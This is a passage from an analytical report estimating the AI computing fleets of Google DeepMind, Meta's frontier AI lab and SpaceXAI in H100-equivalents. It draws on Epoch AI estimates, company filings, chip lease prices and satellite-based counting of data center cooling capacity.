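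For comparison, OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development in 2025, of which about $8 billion paid for its research fleet of nearly 900,000 H100e. Google's costs per chip are lower, because it mostly uses TPUs and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. Epoch AI estimates that Google pays less than $1 per H100e-hour, based partly on a SemiAnalysis estimate that running a TPUv7 costs 44% less than running a GB200. If Google spent $17.5 billion a year, half of it on computing, then at $1 an hour:

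($17.5 billion × 0.5) ÷ ($1 × 8,760) = about 1.0 million H100e

The result is about 670,000 H100e if computing was only a third of the spending, or 1.25 million if it was half but cost $0.80 an hour. Epoch doesn't use this calculation in its main model, because nobody outside Google knows how much of the expense goes to chips, salaries and data. Google may also record some of DeepMind's research under the products it supports.

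Still, a research fleet of around 1 million H100e is plausible, and that alone would be 58% of the internal half of Google's fleet. The chips that run Gemini for consumers would add to that share, so the guess of 57% looks a little low on this evidence.

Google's other businesses are a reason not to raise the estimate of DeepMind's share much. Google earns about as much from advertising as Meta does, and Meta may use around 800,000 H100e to choose posts and advertisements. Epoch's guess leaves about 740,000 H100e for Google's internal work outside DeepMind, which also includes maps, translation and self-driving cars. If Google's advertising systems use as many chips as Meta's, DeepMind's share of the internal half is below 57%.

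### SemiAnalysis's 40%

SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind used roughly 40% of all Google's computing capacity for training, which presumably includes research. This is hard to reconcile with Google's statement about Cloud. DeepMind's training isn't part of Google Cloud, so it must all come from the half that Google uses internally. Training would take up 80% of that half and leave only 10% of Google's total, about 340,000 H100e, for everything else, including Gemini for consumers, the AI summaries in Search, and all of Google's advertising and recommendation systems.

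Together, the two statements would also make DeepMind's share considerably larger. If training uses 40% of Google's total and Gemini for businesses uses 17.5%, they add up to nearly 2 million H100e, not counting consumer use.

The two could be measuring different things. Epoch AI points out that Google didn't say whether its half refers to spending, electrical power or computing speed. A GB200 costs about $15,000 per H100e and a TPUv7 about $5,000. If Google was dividing up spending, and Cloud had most of the Nvidia chips, then Cloud had less than half of the computing power and the internal part had more room for training.

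The Alphabet-level expense of $17.5 billion is another reason to doubt the 40%. That share of the running fleet is about 1.4 million H100e, which would cost $12 billion a year at $1 an hour each. Only about $5.5 billion would remain for researchers' salaries, data and the unrelated corporate costs, while OpenAI spent $11 billion on research and development apart from computing. At $0.70 an hour, the chips would cost $8.4 billion, which is easier to believe. The SemiAnalysis figure is therefore possible but probably high, and it makes the upper part of Epoch's range more plausible than the lower part.

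### How firm the estimate is

Most of the uncertainty in the estimate comes from DeepMind's share of Google's fleet rather than the fleet's size. With everything else at its central value, Epoch's range of 32 to 67% for the share gives estimates from about 1.1 to 2.3 million H100e. The range for the size of Google's owned fleet gives a narrower spread, from about 1.35 to 1.85 million.

The central estimate for DeepMind is 1.58 million H100e, below the 1.74 million estimated for OpenAI, but DeepMind could easily have had more. Epoch AI's May article assumed that Google's chips took one quarter to go into service and estimated that Google had about 4 million H100e running. A 46% share of that would give DeepMind 1.84 million, more than the estimate for OpenAI.

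The central estimate for DeepMind at the end of 2024 is 420,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 214,000 to 775,000. Google owned about 1.36 million H100e at that time, including 916,000 in TPUs. Of that total, about 960,000 was running. Google didn't say how it divided its computing power between Cloud and internal work in 2024, so Epoch AI took DeepMind's overall share from its 2025 model and widened the range to between 25 and 75%, which it calls "a fairly unprincipled guess".

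These figures imply that DeepMind's computing power grew almost fourfold in 2025. This mostly reflects the 3.7-fold growth of Google's owned fleet, because the model assumes nearly the same share for DeepMind in both years. If DeepMind's actual share was much larger or smaller in 2025 than in 2024, the estimate would not reflect that change.

### TPU output and ownership in 2026

Peddie (2026) reports in *Google accelerates TPU cadence for AI* that Alphabet raised its planned capital spending for 2026 to $195–205 billion, more than twice what it spent in 2025. Google also now introduces two TPU models a year instead of one every two years.

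According to Epoch AI, Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled to 2 million H100e in the third quarter, but the number of chips rose by only about 65%, so part of the increase came from faster chips. In Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, describes the start of production shipments of the TPU 8i and says the chip performs at least as well as Nvidia's Vera Rubin.

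Google received all of these chips through 2025, but in the quarter ending in August 2026, Broadcom delivered TPUv7s "in high volume to both Anthropic and Google". Anthropic's planned 1 GW for the year is about 1.4 million H100e. Broadcom shipped about 3 million H100e of TPUs over the second and third quarters, so even if Anthropic received its whole gigawatt in those six months, about 1.6 million H100e remained, nearly all of it for Google. That would have raised Google's TPU fleet to at least 5.3 million H100e, not counting first-quarter deliveries.

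Google has also begun selling TPUs directly. It delivered the first ones to customers' own data centers in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026). Ashkenazi said revenue from these orders was still small and more would come in 2027. Meta is among the companies with TPUs in their own data centers, according to *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* (Tom's Hardware). In October, OpenAI said it planned to buy TPUs, and Oracle became the first major cloud company outside Google to offer them, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

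These sales make Broadcom's revenue a less reliable guide to what Google owns, because counting every TPU Google buys from Broadcom would overcount its fleet when Google sells some of them to other companies. A count based on Broadcom's accounts alone would also miss the TPU 8t, another new version, which Google works on with the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek. From October 2026, Google also rents 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX, which add to the computing power it uses but not to what it owns.

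Outside buyers could soon receive more TPU computing power than Google had in total at the end of 2025. Broadcom expects to supply chips for 5 GW of Anthropic's capacity in 2027 and another 10 GW in 2028, according to Futurum Group's *Broadcom Q3 FY 2026*. At the TPUv7's efficiency, 5 GW is about 7 million H100e. Some of these chips may not be running soon after delivery. *Broadcom Q3 Results* (Millward, 2026) quotes Tan wondering whether the chips Broadcom ships are "going to be deployed on a timely basis".

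It is less clear how much of Google's growth will reach DeepMind. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in July that the company's first priority was to allocate what it needed to compete in frontier AI, Ghoshal reports. The planned shift toward Cloud would by itself reduce DeepMind's share slightly, from 46 to 45%, if Cloud's part of the fleet rose from 50 to 55% and Epoch's other guesses stayed the same. Growing demand from companies that rent TPUs could have a larger effect. If it reduced Gemini's part of Cloud from 35 to 20%, DeepMind's share of the whole fleet would fall to about 39%.

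## Meta's fleet and the part used for frontier AI

Unlike Google, Meta had no cloud business in 2025, so it divided its chips mainly between its AI lab (Meta Superintelligence Labs) and the systems that choose posts and ads for Facebook and Instagram. Meta doesn't disclose the split, but it once announced how many chips it planned to have, which developers rarely do.

### The 2024 target

In January 2024, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote on Instagram that the company would have 350,000 H100s by the end of the year, and almost 600,000 H100-equivalents including other GPUs (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Meta will have 350,000 of Nvidia's fastest AI GPUs*). Reuters (2024) reported the larger number as 600,000 GPUs, which is not the same as 600,000 H100-equivalents because an older A100 counts as only a third of an H100. Meta (2024) repeated the target in March, again in H100-equivalents.

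Zuckerberg's target was a year-end total, so it doesn't show how many H100s Meta needed to buy in 2024. Epoch AI describes the plan as 340,000 Hopper purchases that year, or 12.5% of Nvidia's Hopper sales. But Tom's Hardware cites an Omdia estimate that Meta had already bought about 150,000 Nvidia GPUs. If those were H100s, another 200,000 would have been enough to reach the target, which is close to the 224,000 Hoppers that Omdia estimates Meta bought in 2024. Epoch's estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue implies a little over 300,000.

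Epoch AI estimates Meta's fleet at the end of 2024 as follows:

| Part of the fleet | H100e | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips owned | 603,000 | 448,000–804,000 |
| AMD chips owned | 220,000 | 152,000–320,000 |
| Total owned | 829,000 | 658,000–1.05 million |
| Total running | 562,000 | 368,000–778,000 |

Zuckerberg's "other GPUs" presumably included AMD's MI300, which Meta was also buying, so the target should be compared with an estimate that includes AMD chips. Epoch's estimate of what Meta owned, including AMD, is 38% above the target, while the estimate for Nvidia chips alone matches it almost exactly. Meta may have bought more than it planned, or Epoch's estimate may be too high. Zuckerberg may also have meant chips in service, in which case the right comparison is 562,000, slightly below the target.

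Meta never confirmed that it reached either number by the end of 2024. The closest it came was in 2025, when Wes Bland, a Meta researcher, said at a networking conference that the fleet exceeded 600,000 H100-equivalents, according to Converge Digest. His statement shows that Meta had passed the larger target by then, but not whether it did so by the end of 2024.

### From Meta's total to the lab's

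By the end of 2025, Meta owned Nvidia chips equivalent to 1.84 million H100s and AMD chips equivalent to 458,000. The total of about 2.31 million was nearly three times the estimate for a year earlier and more than OpenAI's whole rented fleet.

The evidence for the AMD count is weaker. It starts from a single Omdia estimate that Meta bought about half of all MI300X chips in 2024. Epoch AI treats this as a high estimate and extends it to 2025 with a range of 30 to 60%. Moving the AMD count to either end of its interval changes the total by only 5 to 7%.

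Meta later set a target of more than 1.3 million GPUs by 2026, according to *Top 5 Meta Data Center Projects 2026*, an article by the consultancy Blackridge Research. If Meta had the same mix of Nvidia chips as OpenAI, its 1.84 million H100e would be about 1.14 million GPUs, and its AMD chips would bring the total past 1.3 million. The estimate is therefore consistent with the target, but this is only a rough check because the target is not a count of the chips Meta has.

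Epoch AI then estimates how much of the fleet was running and how much of that the lab could use:

| Step, end of 2025 | Central estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Owned by Meta | 2.31 million H100e | 1.87–2.84 million |
| Share in operation | 74% | 62–91% |
| Running | 1.72 million H100e | 1.31–2.29 million |
| Lab's share | 52% | 33–81% |
| Meta-owned chips used by the lab | 892,000 H100e | 531,000–1.52 million |
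| Rented from cloud companies | 91,000 H100e | 0–279,000 |
| Total for the lab | 996,000 H100e | 606,000–1.64 million |

Multiplying the central values gives a slightly lower total:

(2.31 million × 0.74 × 0.52) + 91,000 = about 980,000 H100e

The difference arises because Epoch takes the median of many simulated totals, which needn't equal the result of combining the separate medians.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the lab's share of the fleet. Varying only that share over its range gives a total of about 660,000 to 1.48 million H100e, while varying only the size of the running fleet gives about 770,000 to 1.28 million.

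### Why recommendations need so many chips

A recommender system predicts which items a person is most likely to watch, click on or buy. Meta (2025) traces its need for GPUs to short videos, which became popular in the late 2010s. Before that, Facebook mainly ranked posts from a user's friends, typically a few hundred people. To recommend short videos, it had to consider everything anyone had uploaded and rank it separately for each person.

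To do this, the system turns each video into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar videos have similar numbers. A model then uses the sequence of videos a person has clicked on to predict what they will want next. GPUs do this arithmetic much faster than ordinary processors. Meta used its first AI clusters, of about 4,000 GPUs each, to train models of this kind. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, many newer recommenders, such as Meta's GEM, are large transformers, the type of model behind chatbots.

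Running the models also takes a lot of computing power. In 2024, Meta reported hundreds of trillions of AI model runs a day. Even 100 trillion would be about 30,000 a day for each of the 3.4 billion people who use its apps.

Meta earns more than $200 billion a year from advertising. If better recommendations increased that by 1%, they would bring in another $2 billion, enough to rent about 170,000 H100e for a year at the $1.34 an hour that Epoch assumes Meta pays. Meta can therefore justify allocating many chips to recommendation models if bigger models keep producing better results, and SemiAnalysis believes that they do.

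Meta also designs its own chips, called MTIA, and uses them mainly to serve advertisements. Epoch AI leaves them out of Meta's total because Meta had relatively few in 2025. Including them would add little to the estimate for the lab, since they mostly do recommender work. They could still affect the lab indirectly by freeing GPUs in the advertising business for other work.

### Evidence on the split

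In early 2025, Meta said that most of its capital spending that year would go to its core business, including recommenders, rather than to generative AI. Generative AI could still get more than half of the new AI chips, because core business spending also includes things unrelated to AI. Epoch AI gives an example in which the core business takes 51% of capital spending and AI of all kinds takes 70%. The 30% that isn't spent on AI is all part of the core business, which leaves 21% for recommenders and 49% for generative AI, or 70% of the AI spending. But the core business could also take far more than 51%, and then generative AI's share would be much smaller.

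In mid-2025, some outside analysts said on a podcast that 50 to 60% of Meta's GPUs went to recommender systems, which leaves 40 to 50% for frontier AI. SemiAnalysis attributes roughly half of the computing power Meta added in 2025 to its frontier AI lab.

The lab's share of the fleet depends on how many chips it started with as well as its share of the additions. Epoch estimates that Meta's running fleet grew by about 1.16 million H100e in 2025, so half of the additions would be 580,000. If the lab started the year with 248,000, Epoch's central estimate, it ended with 48% of the fleet. But SemiAnalysis assigns the lab a surprisingly small part of the 2024 total. If the lab started with only 50,000, its share at the end of 2025 was about 37%, assuming that Meta didn't move older chips from one use to the other.

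The best evidence for 2024 is a cluster of more than 100,000 H100s that Meta built late that year to train frontier models, including Llama 4. Meta later described a cluster of 129,000 H100s, presumably the same one. That would be 23% of the fleet Meta was running at the time, and the lab probably had other chips. Epoch AI estimates that the lab had 45% of Meta's fleet in 2024 (range 25 to 80%), or 248,000 H100e (124,000 to 480,000).

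The cluster is a somewhat uncertain minimum. Epoch considers it unlikely that recommender teams shared it but can't rule that out. The largest training run Meta disclosed in 2025, for the model Llama 4 Behemoth, used only 32,000 H100s.

Meta then changed its priorities. In 2025, it recruited leading AI researchers with enormous pay offers and spent about $15 billion on a deal that brought in Alexandr Wang, head of the data company Scale AI, to lead the new lab. Zuckerberg promised the lab "industry-leading levels of compute" and by far the most computing power per researcher. But a small lab could have the most chips per researcher and still fewer chips in total than its rivals, and Meta hasn't said who it counts as a researcher.

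Epoch calls its 52% estimate "pretty rough". The analysts' estimates imply a share slightly below half, and the change in priorities is a reason to raise it. The size of the increase depends on how quickly Meta reassigned chips to the lab or gave it new ones, which outsiders can't observe. A share of 40% would be almost as easy to defend and would give the lab about 780,000 H100e, including rented chips.

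### Chips rented from other companies

Meta also began signing large cloud contracts in 2025:

| Provider | Reported value | Approximate value per year |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | $14.2 billion through 2031 | $2.3 billion |
| Google | $10 billion over six years | $1.6 billion |
| Oracle | $20 billion, not officially confirmed | $3.3 billion if over six years |
| Nebius | $3 billion over five years | $0.6 billion |

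These add up to $7 to $8 billion a year, but little of the capacity was probably running by the end of 2025. According to CoreWeave's accounts for the first quarter of 2026, its two largest customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, accounted for 65% of its $2 billion in revenue, and no other customer exceeded 10%. Meta therefore paid CoreWeave at most $200 million that quarter, about a third of the full rate under their contract.

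Epoch AI puts a 25% chance on Meta renting no compute under these contracts at the end of 2025. Its central estimate is that Meta was spending $1.06 billion a year, enough to rent about 90,000 H100e at $1.34 per H100e-hour. For simplicity, Epoch assigns all of this compute to the lab. At the same price, the contracts' full value would rent 600,000 to 680,000 H100e, so rentals could add much more to the lab's total once the capacity arrives. Meta signed another CoreWeave contract in April 2026.

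### The large clusters

Meta's announcements mix clusters that exist with capacity planned for years ahead.

| Cluster | Size Meta announced | Status | H100e running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two clusters for Llama 3 and other work | 24,576 H100s each | Built in late 2023 | 49,000 when built |
| Llama 4 cluster | 129,000 H100s | Built in late 2024 | 129,000 when built |
| Prometheus, Ohio | 1 GW | Partly running | 536,000 in August 2026 |
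| Hyperion, Louisiana | Up to 5 GW | Under construction | None in November 2026 |

The first two clusters each used all the power available in one data center building. To build the next, larger cluster within months, Meta emptied five data centers that were already in use. It isn't clear whether the earlier clusters became part of the larger one, so adding up the rows could count some H100s twice.

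Prometheus occupies traditional data center buildings, space leased from other operators, and weatherproof tents, which Meta can put up faster than buildings. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* estimates that it had 87,000 H100e in October 2025 and 419,000 by mid-January 2026. Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics* reports that a Meta executive has called Prometheus "up and running", but that doesn't show how much of the planned gigawatt is in use.

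An infrared drone video from August 31, 2026, gave a better indication. It showed hot roof vents on four of the six tents beside one of the site's gas power plants. The plant appeared to be running at 69% of capacity, close to the 67% expected with four of the six tents in use. Epoch AI therefore estimated 536,000 H100e and 471 MW of IT power.

Epoch AI's overview of large data centers gives a higher figure for Prometheus, 770,000 H100e. That figure matches the capacity projected for November 30, when two gas plants were due to be fully running, so it is probably based on the schedule rather than a new observation. If the plants were late, the actual capacity could still be near 536,000 H100e.

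Three of Hyperion's nine buildings looked complete in September 2026, but no chips were running there in late November. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projects that the site will have 2.8 million H100e by the end of 2028, when two new gas plants should be ready, and 5.24 million a year later, more than twice Meta's total at the end of 2025. The 5.24 million figure assumes about 2,500 H100e per megawatt, which would require much more efficient chips than the B300s (a type of Blackwell GPU) that Epoch believes Prometheus uses. At Prometheus's efficiency, the same 2.06 GW of IT power would support only about 2.3 million H100e.

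Four smaller sites together have more computing power than Prometheus had in August. Epoch AI's *Meta Temple* estimates 202,000 H100e at a Texas site, and *Meta Huntsville* estimates 167,000 at one in Alabama. Epoch's *AI data centers updates* adds 147,000 at Aiken, South Carolina, and 134,000 at Los Lunas. With Prometheus at 536,000, the five sites total about 1.19 million H100e. Epoch lists their user only as Meta, and some of the chips may run recommenders, so the total doesn't show how much computing power the lab has.

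The sites do give a rough minimum for Meta's growth in 2026. Even if all 419,000 H100e seen at Prometheus in January were already running on December 31, the five sites added at least 416,000 by early November. If the estimate of 1.72 million for the end of 2025 is right and Meta kept its older chips, it had at least 2.1 million H100e running by early November, not counting rentals. The actual total is probably well above that. Meta forecast capital spending of up to $135 billion for 2026, compared with $72 billion in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that third-quarter spending nearly doubled from a year earlier.

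## SpaceXAI's fleet, counted site by site

SpaceXAI had the smallest fleet of the five developers at the end of 2025, but outsiders know the most about it. Nearly all its chips are on two campuses near Memphis, Tennessee, called Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Its parent company, SpaceX, went public in 2026 and now files quarterly accounts. SpaceX wrote in its S-1 prospectus, filed in May, that the two campuses together provided about 1.0 GW of compute power. It later gave the same figure for the whole company's capacity at the end of March, which suggests that few of its chips were elsewhere.

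Epoch AI can therefore count this fleet directly, without inferring its size from revenue or guessing a lab's share of its parent company's chips. Its 90% interval for the fleet's size at the end of 2025 runs from 8% below the central estimate to 24% above it. For Google DeepMind, the interval runs from 36% below to 61% above.

### How to count a site

Epoch AI finds data centers through news reports, permits and satellite photographs. In the photographs, it looks for large cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, a combination that warehouses and factories lack. Photographs taken over time show when a company clears the land, finishes the roofs and installs the equipment.

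The cooling units reveal the most, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, which the site has to remove. Epoch estimates the capacity of each unit from its type, its size, and the number and diameter of its fans, based on the specifications of hundreds of products. It then calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google site in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly what a permit for the site implies. If the owner discloses which chips it has, Epoch can also calculate IT power from them and compare the two results.

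Most estimates are less accurate than the one for Omaha. Depending on how an operator runs its equipment, the true cooling capacity could be half or twice the model's result. Where Epoch AI could compare the model's result with another figure, the result was between 77% and 118% of that figure, but Epoch had tuned the model on some of the same data. Epoch expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth.

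Mistaking one kind of cooling unit for another can cause a much larger error. Epoch first calculated 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of that size, because it mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, although each can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Images also don't show who uses a site or whether the chips have arrived, and many small sites go unnoticed. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's running AI computing power in early December 2026, with a range of 30 to 79%.

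Power records have gaps too. In May 2025, the Colossus 1 campus was receiving 150 MW from the grid and had requested another 150 MW, according to a local utility's document cited by Cleanview, which tracks data center projects. But the 200,000 Hoppers it had by then need about 290 MW with their other IT equipment, before cooling. On-site generators had to make up the difference, so an estimate from the grid connection alone would have missed about half the chips.

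Permits might not have filled this gap. *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) reports that xAI bypassed the grid and permitting by using truck-mounted turbines. For Colossus 2, the company put gas turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster.

### The count through 2025

The chip numbers for Colossus come mainly from the company, and the images help show when each group of chips started running. The table combines the dates and counts in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) with Epoch AI's data on Colossus 1.

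| Running by | Campus | Chips added | H100e added | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 H100s | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 Hoppers | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| During 2025 | Colossus 1 | 30,000 Blackwells | 76,000 | 276,000 |
| October 2025 | Colossus 2 | 110,000 GB200s | 278,000 | 554,000 |
| April 2026 | Colossus 2 | 110,000 GB300s | 278,000 | 832,000 |
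| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 220,000 GB300s | 556,000 | 1,388,000 |

Images of the first phase of Colossus 2 roughly agree with SpaceX's own figures. An image from September 8, 2025, showed 121 chillers, enough for about 200 MW, but the gas turbines weren't fully connected. By October 19, the turbines looked connected and the battery facility looked complete. In its S-1 the following May, SpaceX described the first cluster as about 110,000 GB200s with 210 MW of compute power. Epoch AI takes that to mean the power of the servers alone, and adds its usual allowance for other IT equipment to reach 239 MW. The capacity of the chillers seen in September is somewhat lower, but the difference is smaller than the model's usual error.

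Each year ended partway through a phase. At the end of 2024, xAI was still installing the second 100,000 Hoppers. Epoch AI assumes that about two-thirds of these were running (range roughly 40 to 95%), which gives 167,000 H100e at Colossus 1. It adds about 34,000 H100e at other sites, mainly rented, and arrives at a total of 203,000 (90% interval 171,000 to 237,000).

The best evidence of rented chips is that xAI trained Grok 2 on 20,000 H100s at Oracle in 2024. Later rentals can be only loosely estimated from SpaceX's S-1, which combines cloud computing and "infrastructure" into one expense that rose by about $1.8 billion in 2025. Epoch considers it plausible that xAI was spending $1 to $2 billion a year on cloud computing, enough to rent 57,000 to 114,000 H100e at $2 an hour each. It estimates that xAI was renting 30,000 to 120,000 H100e at the end of 2025.

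Epoch has published two slightly different totals for that date. Its September 2026 announcement gives 615,000 H100e (551,000 to 700,000), and its methodology page gives 635,000 (587,000 to 787,000). The 554,000 H100e at Colossus and a central estimate of 61,000 elsewhere add up to 615,000. The methodology page also includes a one-in-three chance that part of Colossus 2's second cluster was already running. That possibility can only raise the total, which probably explains the extra 20,000.

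An image from January 13, 2026, supports the lower figure. It shows that new cooling equipment for the second cluster was almost complete but apparently not in use, so Epoch AI left its count for the campus unchanged until April. The choice between the two figures changes the total by only 3%.

### From 1.4 million H100e to 1.44 million GPUs

The June 2026 step is less certain than the earlier ones. When SpaceX filed its S-1 in May, the 220,000 additional GB300s were still planned. Epoch AI concluded from images in June that the campus had enough cooling for about 850 MW of IT power and enough generation for about 900 MW. All the chips would need 946 MW, slightly more than either figure.

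SpaceX's later accounts support the count. The "nameplate" compute capacity it reports each quarter rose from 1.0 GW at the end of March to 1.4 GW at the end of June, which matches the "over 400 additional megawatts" it had given for the planned phase. Its two campuses therefore had about 1.4 million H100e in mid-2026, roughly two and a half times as many as at the end of 2025.

In September, *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026) reported that the additions would bring the total in operation to nearly 1.44 million. This total counts physical chips, most of them Blackwells, unlike the mid-year figure, which is similar in size. The added GPUs are GB300s, according to *Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска* (Jin, 2026), a Russian technology news report.

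Subtracting 660,000 from 1.44 million leaves 780,000 GPUs already in place. Colossus 1 has 230,000, which leaves 550,000 for Colossus 2. The newsletter robonomics, in *SpaceX*, also gives 550,000 for that campus. Converted to H100e, the total is:

- Colossus 1: 276,000 H100e
- 550,000 Blackwells at Colossus 2 × 2.53 = about 1.39 million H100e
- 660,000 additional GB300s × 2.53 = about 1.67 million H100e

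The fleet would therefore reach about 3.3 million H100e, more than twice the 1.44 million figure. Without the planned additions, it was about 1.7 million.

SpaceX's latest quarterly figures fit the lower number. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026) reports 1.7 GW of nameplate capacity on September 30, 0.3 GW more than in June. SpaceX's S-1 implies 2,000 watts per GB300, so 0.3 GW would power about 150,000 of them and bring the fleet to nearly 1.8 million H100e. Because SpaceX rounds to the nearest 0.1 GW, the increase could also be 110,000 GPUs, which would bring Epoch's mid-year count to 780,000.

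SpaceX's chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, expected nearly 2 GW by the end of October and 2.5 to 3 GW by the end of the year. By the same conversion, the year-end range is 2.8 to 3.4 million H100e. The 660,000 additional GPUs would need about 1.3 GW in total, so they would all be running by then only if SpaceX reached the top of Johnsen's range. SpaceX's quarterly report, *Form 10-Q* (2026), lists power and GPUs among the things its expansion depends on.

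The September plan also far exceeded Epoch AI's projection from six weeks earlier. Based on the buildings and cooling equipment it could see, Epoch expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.82 million H100e in early 2027, or 2.1 million with Colossus 1. Satellite images are good evidence of what a company has built, but they are much less reliable for predicting how many chips it will add.

### The leases

Epoch AI assumes that SpaceXAI used all the chips at Colossus until May 2026. SpaceX then began renting out large parts of the site, so the chips its lab uses are no longer the same as the chips it owns.

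Anthropic was the first customer. It leases Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026 while SpaceX handed over the capacity. Either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, according to the S-1 passage quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI. In the same passage, SpaceX wrote that it was training its own model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2.

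Google signed next, on June 5. It pays $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, along with CPUs, memory and other components. From the end of 2026, either side can give 90 days' notice to end the deal. The startup Reflection AI has a deal at $150 million a month, but Epoch AI doesn't say how many chips it covers.

Anthropic kept adding capacity. Forlini reports that the company's prospectus describes a series of deals with SpaceX between May and October, worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. Payments should reach about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, according to *Anthropic成SpaceX最大单一客户* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

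The $120.5 billion is a maximum, equal to about 39 months at the full fee. The amended terms cover two agreements, and *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates that either company could give notice on one from January 2027 and on the other from March. If either company gave notice on both as early as possible, both agreements would be over by the end of May, and Anthropic would have paid less than $20 billion from December on.

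In SpaceX's accounts, an unnamed "Customer B" provided 34.5% of third-quarter revenue, and Bloomberg identified it as Anthropic, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*. SpaceX's revenue that quarter was $14.575 billion, so Anthropic paid about $5.0 billion. The original lease would have cost only $3.75 billion, so some of the additional capacity was probably already in service. The payment also nearly matches the $5.0 billion of short-term computing that Anthropic reported for the quarter, which suggests that SpaceX supplied most or all of it.

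These payments made up about two-thirds of the revenue of SpaceX's AI segment, which also includes the social network X, Grok subscriptions and Cursor, a maker of coding tools that SpaceX acquired in 2026. The segment brought in more than the company's Starlink satellite internet business, according to *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026).

### The price per H100e-hour

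Google's lease gives the clearest price, because the number of GPUs is public. The filing doesn't name the model, but Epoch AI presumes they are Blackwells, which makes them about 278,000 H100e. With 730 hours in an average month, the price is:

$920 million ÷ (278,000 × 730) = about $4.53 per H100e-hour

Google is therefore paying about three times the $1.30 to $1.60 in SemiAnalysis's August 2025 survey. Per chip, it pays about $11.46 an hour, compared with $3.96 for a GB300 in the survey. If the GPUs were Hoppers, Google would be paying nearly nine times the 2025 price of an H100, so it is safe to assume they are Blackwells.

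The price per H100e-hour of Anthropic's original lease depends on how much of Colossus 2 it includes. Colossus 1 alone would cost $6.20 per H100e-hour. robonomics estimates that Anthropic also got about 95,000 GPUs at Colossus 2, which would bring the lease to about 516,000 H100e and lower the price to $3.32. At Google's price, the fee would pay for only about 378,000 H100e, or Colossus 1 and some 40,000 Blackwells. A lower price than Google's would make sense, since most of the chips at Colossus 1 are older.

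Contract length probably doesn't explain the price. Short contracts usually cost more because the customer can leave, but Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, wrote about the Anthropic lease that "the short term was our request", according to Cape Fear Advisors. If so, Anthropic wasn't paying extra for flexibility, and the price more likely reflects how scarce large clusters were in 2026. Google's fee covers more than GPUs, but this can't explain much of the difference because cloud rentals normally include CPUs and memory. Google also reportedly owns about 6% of SpaceX, so it may have cared about more than the price.

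Google pays $11 billion a year to rent 110,000 GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceX spent less than that, about $9.5 billion, on Colossus 2's second cluster, which has the same number of GPUs, including the building and power equipment. SpaceX still has to pay for electricity and staff, but it could recover its investment in about a year.

Such prices can badly distort fleet estimates based on spending. Dividing Google's annual fee by a 2025 price of $1.50 per H100e-hour would give 840,000 H100e, three times the true number. Anthropic's third-quarter payments to SpaceX would be enough to rent roughly 500,000 H100e at Google's price and 700,000 at $3.32. This suggests that Anthropic's total fleet is more likely to be in the lower part of the range given earlier.

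An estimate based on SpaceXAI's own cloud bills would be too low. At the end of 2025, it would have included perhaps 60,000 H100e and missed the 554,000 that the company owned. Capital spending would have been a better guide then, but it now also pays for chips that other companies use.

### Chips owned and chips left for the lab

Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI had about 1.1 million H100e available in mid-2026, after subtracting Colossus 1. That is probably somewhat high, because Epoch didn't subtract Anthropic's part of Colossus 2. The table roughly adjusts for all the leases, using prices between $3.32 and $4.53 per H100e-hour to estimate the number of chips where it is unknown. Only the table's chip counts for 2025 and mid-2026 are Epoch's estimates.

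| Date | Running at SpaceX's sites | Rented to Anthropic | Rented to Google and Reflection | Left for SpaceXAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-2025 | 0.55 million H100e | none | none | 0.55 million |
| Mid-2026 | 1.39 million | 0.4–0.5 million | little or none | 0.9–1.0 million |
| Early October 2026 | about 1.7 million | 0.5–0.7 million | about 0.3 million | 0.7–0.9 million |
| End-2026, if on schedule | 2.8–3.4 million | 0.9–1.3 million | about 0.3 million | 1.2–2.2 million |

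SpaceX's fleet roughly tripled in the first nine months of 2026, but the computing power left for its lab, SpaceXAI, grew by perhaps a quarter to two-thirds. The amount left for the lab may have shrunk between mid-year and October, as Google's lease took effect and Anthropic's grew. A ranking by owned chips would show SpaceX catching up quickly with OpenAI's 2025 fleet, although much of the new capacity was serving Google and Anthropic, which compete with SpaceXAI. Epoch plans to count Cursor's computing power together with SpaceXAI's, since the two teams develop models jointly.

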